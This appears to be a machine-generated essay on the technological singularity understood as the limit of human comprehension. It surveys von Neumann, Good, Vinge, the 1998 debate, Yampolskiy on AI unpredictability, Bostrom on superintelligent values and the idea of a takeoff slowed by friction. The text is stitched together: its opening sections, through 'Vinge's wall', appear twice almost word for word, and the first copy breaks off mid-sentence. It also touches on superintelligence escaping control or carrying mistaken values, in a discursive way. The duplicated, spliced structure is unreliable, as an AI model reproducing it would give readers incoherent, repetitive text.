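# The singularity as the limit of human comprehension, and the argument that economic friction will prevent it

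## What "singularity" means when defined by human understanding

The technological singularity is a proposed break in history that technology would cause, most often through machines more intelligent than people. Writers who use the term agree that the change would be very large but disagree about what would change. Some mean the speed of change, others the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and others a point past which an unaided human could no longer understand or predict what was happening. This last meaning is the incomprehension definition, in which human understanding fails while the technology carries on. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its best-known form, and it has since passed into reference works. EBSCO's *Technological singularity*, for instance, describes technology surpassing human control and understanding. These are two different losses,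 since a sailor can understand a storm without controlling it, and people rode horses for millennia with little idea of how a horse works.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function or some other object has no defined value, or where, in the wording that Elias, in *There is no singularity*, quotes, it "ceases to be well-behaved". The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Growth can have one too, though the familiar kind of growth does not. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at first by 1% a year. If the rate stays at 1%, the curve is exponential: it reaches about 2.7 after a century and has a finite value at every later date. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so that at size 2 it grows by 2% a year and at size 10 by 10%. Then

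dx/dt = 0.01x², which gives x(t) = 1 / (1 − 0.01t).

The quantity reaches 2 in year 50, 10 in year 90 and 100 in year 99. In year 100 the formula divides by zero. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the singularity is a warning that the equation has stopped describing the quantity.

Physicists face the same problem with black holes. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that theoretical models assume gravity compresses a black hole's whole mass into a vanishingly small volume, near which the calculated attraction approaches infinity. The equations fail at this singularity. An outside observer's view ends farther out, at the event horizon, the boundary from within which nothing, including light, can escape. Writers on technology tend to conflate the two. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) compared the world beyond the technological singularity to whatever an event horizon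 hides. Most uses of "singularity" to mean "unknowable" likewise describe the horizon, since a singularity in the strict sense would only show that we need a better model.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The first known use of "singularity" to describe technology is second-hand. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician, who had died in 1957. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves more wildly than if it simply went to infinity. Nobody can now say whether von Neumann meant the term technically. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase,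 and in the file of letters Oppenheimer and Ulam (1957), *Ulam Obituary*, Ulam described his first draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected.

Ulam's sentence doesn't mention understanding. Human affairs could cease to continue as we know them and still be clear to everyone involved. Later retellings added the idea that people would no longer understand what was happening. A summary of a talk by the novelist Bruce Sterling, in *The Singularity* (Sterling, 2004), describes von Neumann as speaking of change "beyond social control or even comprehension". Vinge also came to credit von Neumann with the idea that the situation would become unknowable.

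The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

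Good's argument shows less about speed than the word "explosion" suggests. If a machine can design a better machine, improvement continues for at least one more step, but that premise doesn't determine how long each step takes or whether later steps get harder. Good also didn't claim that people would be unable to understand the results. A student may still be able to follow a proof written by a far better mathematician.

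### Vinge's wall

Vinge came to the subject through a problem in writing fiction. In the 1960s the magazine editor John W. Campbell turned down a story of his about a human with superhuman intelligence, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first "in-print fling" at the idea. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He added that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war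 in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

The full statement came ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways to get there: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He would be surprised, he said, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window he still stood by in a talk of 2010|

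## What "singularity" means when defined by human understanding

The technological singularity is a proposed break in history that technology would cause, most often through machines more intelligent than people. Writers who use the term agree that something very large would change, but disagree about what. Some mean the speed of change, and others mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence. A third group uses the incomprehension definition, in which the singularity is the point past which an unaided human could no longer understand or predict events, though the technology itself would carry on. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave this definition its best-known form, and it has since passed into reference works. EBSCO's *Technological singularity* describes technology surpassing both human control and human understanding. These are different losses, since a sailor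 can understand a storm without controlling it, and people rode horses for millennia with little idea of how a horse works.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function or some other object has no defined value, or where, in the wording that Elias, in *There is no singularity*, quotes, it "ceases to be well-behaved". The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Growth can have one too, though the familiar kind of growth does not. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at first by 1% a year. If the rate stays at 1%, the curve is exponential: it reaches about 2.7 after a century and has a finite value at every later date. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so that at size 2 it grows by 2% a year and at size 10 by 10%. Then

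dx/dt = 0.01x², which gives x(t) = 1 / (1 − 0.01t).

The quantity reaches 2 in year 50, 10 in year 90 and 100 in year 99. In year 100 the formula divides by zero. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the singularity is a sign that the equation has stopped describing the quantity.

Physicists have the same problem with black holes. As SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains, theoretical models assume that gravity compresses the whole mass into a vanishingly small volume, and close to that volume the calculated attraction approaches infinity. The equations fail at this singularity, but an outside observer's view ends farther out, at the event horizon, the boundary from within which nothing, including light, can escape. Writers on technology tend to conflate the two. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) compared the world beyond the technological singularity to whatever an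 event horizon hides, and most uses of "singularity" to mean "unknowable" rely on the same comparison, since a singularity in the strict sense would only mean that we need a better model.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The earliest well-known use of the word for technology is second-hand. It comes from a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in 1957, and which appeared in 1958 (Ulam, in *John von Neumann*). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves more wildly than by simply going to infinity. Nobody can now say whether von Neumann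 meant the term technically, because the sentence is Ulam's paraphrase. In the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1957), in *Ulam Obituary*, Ulam described his first draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected.

Ulam's sentence contains nothing about understanding. Human affairs as we know them could end while everyone involved still understood what was happening. Later retellings added the idea that people would not understand the change. In the published summary of a talk by the novelist Bruce Sterling (Sterling 2004, in *The Singularity*), von Neumann is described as speaking of change "beyond social control or even comprehension". Vinge also later credited von Neumann with the idea that the situation would become unknowable.

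The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

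Good's argument establishes that if a machine can design a better machine, improvement continues for at least one more step. It does not establish how long each step takes or whether later steps get harder, so it supports less about speed than the word "explosion" suggests. Good also did not claim, in this passage, that people would find the results unintelligible. A student who is much less able than a mathematician may still follow the mathematician's proof once it is written out.

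### Vinge's wall

Vinge came to the subject through a problem in writing fiction. Early in his career, the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected his story about a superintelligent human, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling" at the idea. In it he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He added that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between,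 to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge (1993) gave the full statement ten years later in a paper for a NASA symposium, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and saw four ways to get there: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) still stood by that window. The paper's famous "opaque wall" across the future describes what science-fiction writers felt when they tried to work out in detail what technology might do. Their most diligent extrapolations led to something they could not know, and did so sooner and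 sooner.

Vinge thought the world after the singularity would be hard for humans to understand partly because of speed. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would outpace people as people outpace animals. But he thought a difference in the kind of mind mattered more than speed. He called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and a different kind of mind "strong superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy living. In an interview reported in Singularity Weblog's *What Is the Singularity?*, he compared our understanding of the new reality to a goldfish's understanding of modern civilization.

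Others have used the word for a failure to understand that comes only from the pace of change. In a 1989 story quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, one of Marc Stiegler's characters defines the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. A person overwhelmed in this way could catch up if everything paused for ten years, so slowing technology down would help them. It would not help Vinge's goldfish, which could not catch up even with the pause.

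### The 1998 discussion and a milder claim

The economist Robin Hanson thought that talk about the singularity ranged too widely to test anything, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each of them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The commenters included the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson also invited Good, Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, but they did not contribute. The exchange is a good record of how people already interested in the idea argued about it, but they were a poor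 sample of wider opinion.

In his replies, Vinge said he was used to people doubting that a human-equivalent mind could be built. These critics mostly accepted that it could, but disputed his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He restated his view that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also denied that anything need become infinite. He had wanted "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary.

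That is much weaker than a world far beyond our understanding. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, so it has no obvious date, which makes "point" an awkward name for it. Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the strong version, though he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) returned to the strong wording, saying that later events would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Both versions are still in use, and an argument that refutes the strong one may not refute the weaker one.

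### Rival definitions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity by the pace of change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes his description of technological change so rapid, and its impact so deep, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". In economic terms, income growth should speed up as that moment approaches, although Kurzweil was reluctant in his 2005 book to forecast GDP from his ideas. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he gives 2029 as the date for an AI that can do everything a human being can, and 2045 for the singularity itself, when people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Since this merger is how people keep up, the same event could leave an enhanced person well informed and an unenhanced neighbour baffled.

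Everyday usage has moved back towards Good's idea. Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) reported that Silicon Valley was using the word for the point at which AI becomes self-improving and more powerful than humankind. Calum Chace has added an "economic singularity", the day when machines can do everything people do for money, but cheaper, better and faster. Chace (2025) distinguishes this from the technological singularity, by which he means superintelligence, and expects human inertia to hold back automation until the economic singularity arrives.

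The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg distinguished three versions of the singularity, which the critic Damien Broderick set out in his contribution to the 1998 discussion. In the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable, by augmentation or by copying their minds into computers. The Inflexion Point is the place on an S-shaped curve of progress where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on, because it has become too strange. Vinge accepted the Prediction Horizon as part of what he had meant. This horizon depends on the observer, though. A forecaster in 1900 also had one, and lived past it into a world that seemed ordinary by then. People could pass the Inflexion Point while still understanding everything, and they couldn't be sure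 they had passed it until some time afterwards.

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky instead sorted views of the singularity by argument, into three major schools. Kurzweil's accelerating-change school holds that technology speeds up because it feeds on itself. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than we can foresee. Good's intelligence-explosion school holds that intelligence able to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky observed that these claims support one another in modest form but conflict in strong form. For example, if a smooth curve lets us predict the dates of future inventions, then the future is not unpredictable, as the strong event-horizon claim requires it to be.

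### Whose understanding, and of what

Unlike the other definitions, the incomprehension definition leaves open whose understanding counts. If the test is whether ordinary people understand the technology around them, most failed it long ago. Singularity Weblog asks who knows the technical details of a smartphone or a car. The SF Encyclopedia notes a related suggestion that life linked by internet and mobile phone is already beyond what earlier versions of our own culture could have predicted, so some version of the singularity has already happened. To mark anything new, the definition has to mean that no unaided human could understand the technology, not even a specialist with time to study it.

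A definition based on human understanding also needs to specify what people would fail to understand. It might be how a machine works inside, why a design it produced works, or what is happening to the society that uses the design. Someone could understand one of these without the others, and understanding something is also different from being able to predict it. Meteorologists understand the atmosphere rather well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now. In the chapter *The Singularity* (Long Now Foundation), Stewart Brand complained that people had begun to treat events a few decades off as "not just unknown, but unknowable". The future is normally unknown, but calling it unknowable is a stronger claim, and one that is disputed for reasons discussed later.

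### Takeoff, diffusion and friction

A transition to superhuman AI is called a hard takeoff if it takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff if it takes years to decades. Vinge expected a hard takeoff but hoped for a soft one, which he thought would be much safer. In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he wrote that in a soft takeoff, even when the transition began and ended might be open to debate.

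Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries after its invention. Friction is anything outside the technology itself that slows its effects, such as costs, regulation, institutions, popular resistance, or old systems that do not work with new ones. The argument that friction will prevent a singularity is mostly about diffusion. Vinge touched on the possibility in 1993, when he wrote that progress without superhuman minds would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Sterling replied that this sounded like a great description of the current epoch.

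A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose that in 2040 a laboratory builds a machine somewhat better than the laboratory's engineers at designing such machines. It designs a successor, and after five generations in one year the process stalls for lack of chips. The last machine proposes drugs that work, but no specialist can understand why, even after years of study. Regulators still require full trials, hospitals buy slowly, and power lines take a decade to build. World output keeps growing at 3% a year, and most people's daily lives change little.

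| Definition | Has a singularity occurred? |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | No. Neither growth nor daily life has changed much. |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes, although it stalled. Machines designed better machines and left human designers behind. |
| Incomprehension, strong form | Only in part. The drugs are beyond human understanding, and the economy around them is not. |
| Incomprehension, mild form | Yes. Progress in medicine has become less understandable in kind. |
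| Prediction Horizon | For medicine, yes. Forecasts of world output made in 2030 held up well. |
| Inflexion Point | Perhaps. Only later records could tell. |

Friction accounts for almost all of the first row. Without the trials, the slow hospitals and the ten-year power lines, the same machine might transform human life within a few years. But the drugs would be just as hard to understand as they are with the delay.

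## Whether superhuman minds would be beyond our understanding

"Incomprehensible" can refer to several different failures of understanding. No specialist could explain why the imagined drugs of 2040 worked, but a patient who took one would still know that she would get better, which is what she most wanted to know. Much of the argument over Vinge's claim has come from people disputing one kind of failure while he was arguing for another.

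A superhuman mind could be beyond our understanding in four senses. We might be unable to predict the details of what it does, such as which molecule it designs to treat a disease. We might be unable to predict the outcome, such as whether the disease disappears or whether people survive. We might be unable to follow even a patient explanation of why its methods work. Or we might be unable to imagine the experience of being such a mind. One of these failures can occur without another. For example, doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed explanation of how they work, but still predicted correctly that nearly all their patients would wake up.

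In his comment in the 1998 discussion, Bostrom similarly divided the singularity into Verticality, meaning extremely fast technological development, Superintelligence, the creation of minds greater than ours, and Unpredictability, the claim that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. If the first two came true and Unpredictability failed, he considered it a purely verbal question whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. But he thought it a mistake to build Unpredictability into the definition. If nobody can foresee how present actions will affect the later world, people have no reason to try to make that world a good one. Vinge replied that Verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, so speed was never central to his idea.

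### Predicting the winner without the moves

The claim about details has the most support. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

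The proof applies only to someone who predicts every decision by thought alone. Anyone can predict a chess master's move when only one move is legal, and a person with a second copy of the machine might predict its choices by running the copy, without being clever. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has some given behaviour. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones designed to be easy to check.

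Even where the details are out of reach, the outcome may not be. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, of a "weird balance" between the unpredictability of an intelligent agent's actions and the predictability of their outcomes. Chess shows how lopsided this balance can be. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns the difference D between two ratings into the stronger player's expected score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half:

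E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 400-point rating gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point gap gives 0.99, so a spectator who knows only the two ratings can say who will probably win. Predicting the stronger player's moves is much harder. Even with a generous 90% chance of guessing each move correctly, the spectator would have about a 1.5% chance of guessing 40 in a row (0.9^40). With a 50% chance per move, that falls to about one in a trillion.

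A program that picked legal moves at random would be at least as hard to guess as the strong player, but it would lose. The spectator can predict the strong player's result because he knows what the player is trying to do and how good the player is at it. According to Yampolskiy, the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know what it would decide on each turn and could predict only that it would try to win. The reference site Arbital, which he also quotes, calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

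Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is, though, because a game has only three possible results and everyone knows which one the machine is built to seek. An instruction such as "make the world better" has no outcome that all observers would recognize as success. Yampolskiy adds that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Even if we predict the result correctly, we don't know which path the machine will take or whether it will harm something we care about along the way.

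### Whether outcomes stay predictable

Few people have consistently defended the claim that we could not predict outcomes at all. Yudkowsky came close to it in 1998. He argued that our assumptions about life rest on evolution, the large-scale laws of physics and game theory, and that none of these would survive the singularity. When asked what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet in the same comment he spoke of the Earth and Sun being reshaped into computing elements, which is a fairly specific prediction about an outcome. He gave up most of this position with his later point about agents and outcomes.

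The selection of posts from the email debate by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) ends with a joke by Mitchell Porter, one of the commenters, who announced that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. If outcomes were wholly unpredictable, Porter's method would work as well as any other. Nielsen made the same point seriously. He argued that to predict something is to assign unequal probabilities to different futures. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good grounds for thinking it very likely. The claim that nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman machines therefore implies that we have no grounds for preferring any forecast to any other, which Nielsen called ridiculous.

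Nielsen's own method was to rule things out. Under special relativity, a device that could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a good reason to think that no machine, however intelligent, will build one. Theories we already have may contain more such limits. In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics from the 1920s. Computer science also sets limits. The problem called Succinct Circuit Value is to find the output of a very large circuit from a short description of it. A few hundred bits can describe a circuit with more logic gates than the observable universe has atoms, and mathematicians have proved that no conventional computer can solve the problem efficiently in general. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable.

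These exclusions leave open most of what people would like to know. Knowing that nothing can travel faster than light, for example, doesn't tell us whether human beings will still exist. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even within our own society. But he also thought superintelligent machines might have no interest in running human affairs, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. The parts of life they left alone would then stay as predictable as before.

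Bostrom tried to predict what would happen after the arrival of superintelligence, as well as what could not happen. He argued that a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world fit its values, and that its creators could choose those values. He therefore proposed forecasting the later world from what the people likely to build the first superintelligence care about. Each plausible value defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Bostrom suggested that history would follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks" toward these attractors. Whatever the values, he expected colonization to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

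Most of this argument depends on the creators giving the machine the values they intended, as Bostrom acknowledged when he said that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with other values. If such mistakes are likely, the forecast has to cover every value that an error might produce, and the small number of tracks becomes a large one. Some predictions would still hold. Yampolskiy notes that sufficiently intelligent agents with quite different final goals should converge on the same intermediate ones. Arbital illustrates this with a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could work out that it moved energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for.

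Vinge's admirers liked to say that a superhuman mind would be to us as we are to insects. In the first post that Finney and colleagues reprint, the programmer Hal Finney took the comparison literally. Insects probably understand nothing in our sense, but a butterfly's instincts amount to a model of the world, which it uses to find flowers and keep away from large animals. In that model, a human being is a possible threat, which is right often enough to be useful, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have models good enough to live off us. By analogy, we might predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that our concepts can describe, but miss nearly everything else.

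This answers the claim that we could predict nothing, but it is less comforting than Finney's tone implies. Natural selection tuned those instincts over many generations, as insects with wrong models died. A butterfly's model covers only the kinds of encounters its ancestors survived, so it can correctly avoid a farmer but cannot foresee that he is about to plough up the meadow.

### Whether we could follow an explanation

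Hanson's main objection to Vinge was to the idea that superhuman minds could not be explained to us. The goldfish comparison places all creatures on one scale of intelligence and supposes that none can understand another much higher on it. Hanson thought this overlooked a jump between goldfish, which fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, and people, who have a general language that can express an enormous range of claims and sciences of mind that help them describe minds unlike their own. The most successful new minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. People had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Groups also understand things that no single member does, so humanity's understanding need not be limited to what one person can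 grasp.

Another commenter, Damien Sullivan, supported the argument with the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any calculation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People seem able to act as one by following rules with pencil and paper. If so, a person could in principle work through anything a greater mind computes. Sullivan compared the gap between such a mind and ours to the gap between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. He thought that only a gap like the one between a computer and a wristwatch would be a difference in kind, and that belief in such a gap above us was a matter of faith. In his view, a broad-minded person "given time and data" could understand anything a greater mind did.

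Retracing the reasoning of a much faster mind could take a person impractically long. If a mind a thousand times faster than ours spends one day on a proof, a person needs a thousand days, or about 2.7 years, to work through the same steps. If the mind is a million times faster, the person needs about 2,700 years. Sullivan accepted that minds a thousand times faster might overwhelm us in practice. A person can also work through a calculation without understanding it. A clerk who performed every arithmetical step of a chess program by hand would arrive at a strong move and might still know nothing about chess. Universality guarantees that a person can carry out the steps, but they may not add up to an explanation short enough to hold in mind.

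The novelist Greg Egan has built much of his fiction on a view like Sullivan's. A commenter in *greg egan and the incomprehensible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes Egan's space of possible minds as having a "down" and endless ways "sideways" from us, but no meaningful "up". The commenter objects that this requires an unlikely coincidence, because the only level of general intelligence would have to be exactly the level that hominids needed to build an agricultural civilization. It would be simpler to suppose that many levels exist and that we stopped at the first one that allowed farming. But if general intelligence is what made farming possible, there is no coincidence, because the first species to reach that threshold would also be the first to farm. Neither side's argument settles whether there are further thresholds above that one.

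The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram sees merit in both sides of this dispute in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that systems above a low threshold can all perform equally sophisticated computations, so he says there would be little to discuss if the subject were computation in general. But he also observes that artificial neural networks seem to have passed one threshold of capability after another as they grew, and he asks what might appear far beyond the roughly 10^14 connections of a human brain. Two minds that could compute the same things given unlimited time can still differ greatly in what they can grasp within a few days.

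A greater mind might also simplify its ideas for us. In an essay for Singularity Weblog, the economist Ted Chu argues that metaphor would let us understand such minds. Few people truly grasp relativity or quantum mechanics, but we make sense of them by comparing them to familiar things. If we can describe nuclear power to hunter-gatherers, he asks, why could advanced beings not describe their civilization to us? They probably could through metaphor, but a metaphor seldom gives listeners a way to check what they are told. A hunter-gatherer who hears that a reactor is a fire that burns without wood has learned something true, but still cannot tell a good reactor design from a dangerous one. Anyone deciding whether to trust a superhuman proposal would need to be able to make that kind of distinction.

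Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and he sketched a superhuman that Hanson might find easy to accept. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. Beneath it, a far larger system would sift and combine vast amounts of information, so that the creature would seem like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind is easy to picture, and Hanson is right to that extent. But the creature might be unable to explain how it reached its decisions, just as people often cannot say how they recognized a face. We would then understand what kind of mind it was but be unable to follow any of its particular judgements. Experiments could measure how much people learn from machines that outplay them at chess and Go.

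### Whether we could imagine the experience

Bostrom readily conceded that we might be unable to imagine what posthumans experience. If a superintelligence filled the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we could describe that universe in the abstract and still have no idea how its pleasures would feel. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He added that this would not stop us from usefully predicting much of what they did.

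Vinge also considered this kind of strangeness in his 1993 essay, where he asked what happens when minds can copy and merge pieces of themselves, and when a self can grow or shrink. In a post of 19 September 1998 that Finney and colleagues include, he compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, which "enhancement" seems a badly inadequate word for. Sullivan pointed out in the same debate that people could dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist observed "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". Such an event would fully satisfy the claim about experience without showing up in a growth model.

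Being unable to imagine a mind's experience is too weak a test for a singularity, though. Bats already meet it, since no sighted person can imagine how echolocation feels to them, and they have existed for some fifty million years. The claim about experience matters most to novelists, who have to write from a character's point of view. They also have to supply details, since a story cannot simply report that the stronger side won. Experience and details are the hardest things to know about a greater mind, which may be why Vinge's wall looked so opaque to the writers who first encountered it. A forecaster can often manage with outcomes alone.

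### Markets and weather

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected on his blog to defining the singularity as a point past which we cannot predict. By that definition, he wrote, the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. He argued that futurists already have a poor record, so an unpredictable future would be nothing new. When a reader replied that we at least know what the world will be like in general, Szabo asked how many people in the early 1950s had foreseen life after the sexual revolution, or how many in the 1440s had foreseen a society in which most people could read.

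Another reader replied that our forecasts of markets and weather are much better than blind guesses. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and their swings follow a known pattern, with more extreme days than a bell curve would give. Climate scientists' estimates of warming differ by only a few degrees, but we could not say whether there would be any people after the singularity. As with the weather, the broad behaviour of physical systems can often be predicted even when the details can't. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. The exact future state of some automata can be learned only by running them, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules can reproduce their large-scale behaviour.

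The table sets out how Szabo's examples compare with a bat and with a superhuman mind.

| | Details unpredictable? | Outcome unpredictable? | Explanation beyond us? | Experience unimaginable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather two months ahead | Yes | No. Seasonal averages hold. | No | Does not arise |
| Share prices next year | Yes | Partly. The usual range of returns is known, but crashes still surprise people. | No | Does not arise |
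| A hunting bat | Mostly | No. It will catch insects. | No | Yes |
| A superhuman mind | Yes | Disputed. It depends on knowing the mind's goals. | Disputed | Probably |

Szabo's objection defeats any version of the incomprehension definition that rests only on our inability to predict details, since many familiar things would then qualify. It does not affect the claim about explanation, because meteorologists can explain why they cannot forecast the weather on a distant afternoon. His historical examples are harder to dismiss. A scholar of the 1440s could not have predicted outcomes such as mass literacy and its effects, but could have understood them if someone from the future had explained them. Only the claim about explanation, out of the four, would therefore distinguish Vinge's singularity from earlier surprises.

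### Whether an observer's horizon can have a date

Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become qualitatively less understandable, committed him to very little. His post of 16 September 1998, which Finney and colleagues reprint, added that the claim left the form of the later world "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up on his plan for a focused debate, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". But he also found the refined wording hard to object to, and decided that the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of further progress could produce a world we would struggle to imagine, but Vinge was saying that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

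If the singularity is defined as the limit of human comprehension, its timing depends on the observer. The futurist Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commenters, preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer and can be entered at many points. He thought it had already arrived for most people, since they had no working model of the civilization around them and would find the future about equally confusing whatever its pace. Research organizations, meanwhile, might come to predict the whole system better than anyone before them. Michael Lorrey argued, in a post that Finney and colleagues reprint, that people see farther as they become more intelligent, so they never reach the singularity. Sullivan placed it in the past, because no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 and companies already do things too complex for any human mind to grasp.

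They disagree this widely because each chose a different observer. Chislenko takes the view of the average person, Lorrey that of someone being enhanced along the way, and Sullivan that of a single unaided individual. The horizon at sea also depends on the observer. As a boat leaves harbour, someone on the beach loses sight of its waterline about 5 kilometres out, while a keeper at the top of a 50-metre lighthouse can follow it to about 25 kilometres. If the boat travels at 20 kilometres an hour, it vanishes an hour later for the keeper, and it never vanishes for its passengers. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because the person who came out of it might not be the same person who went in.

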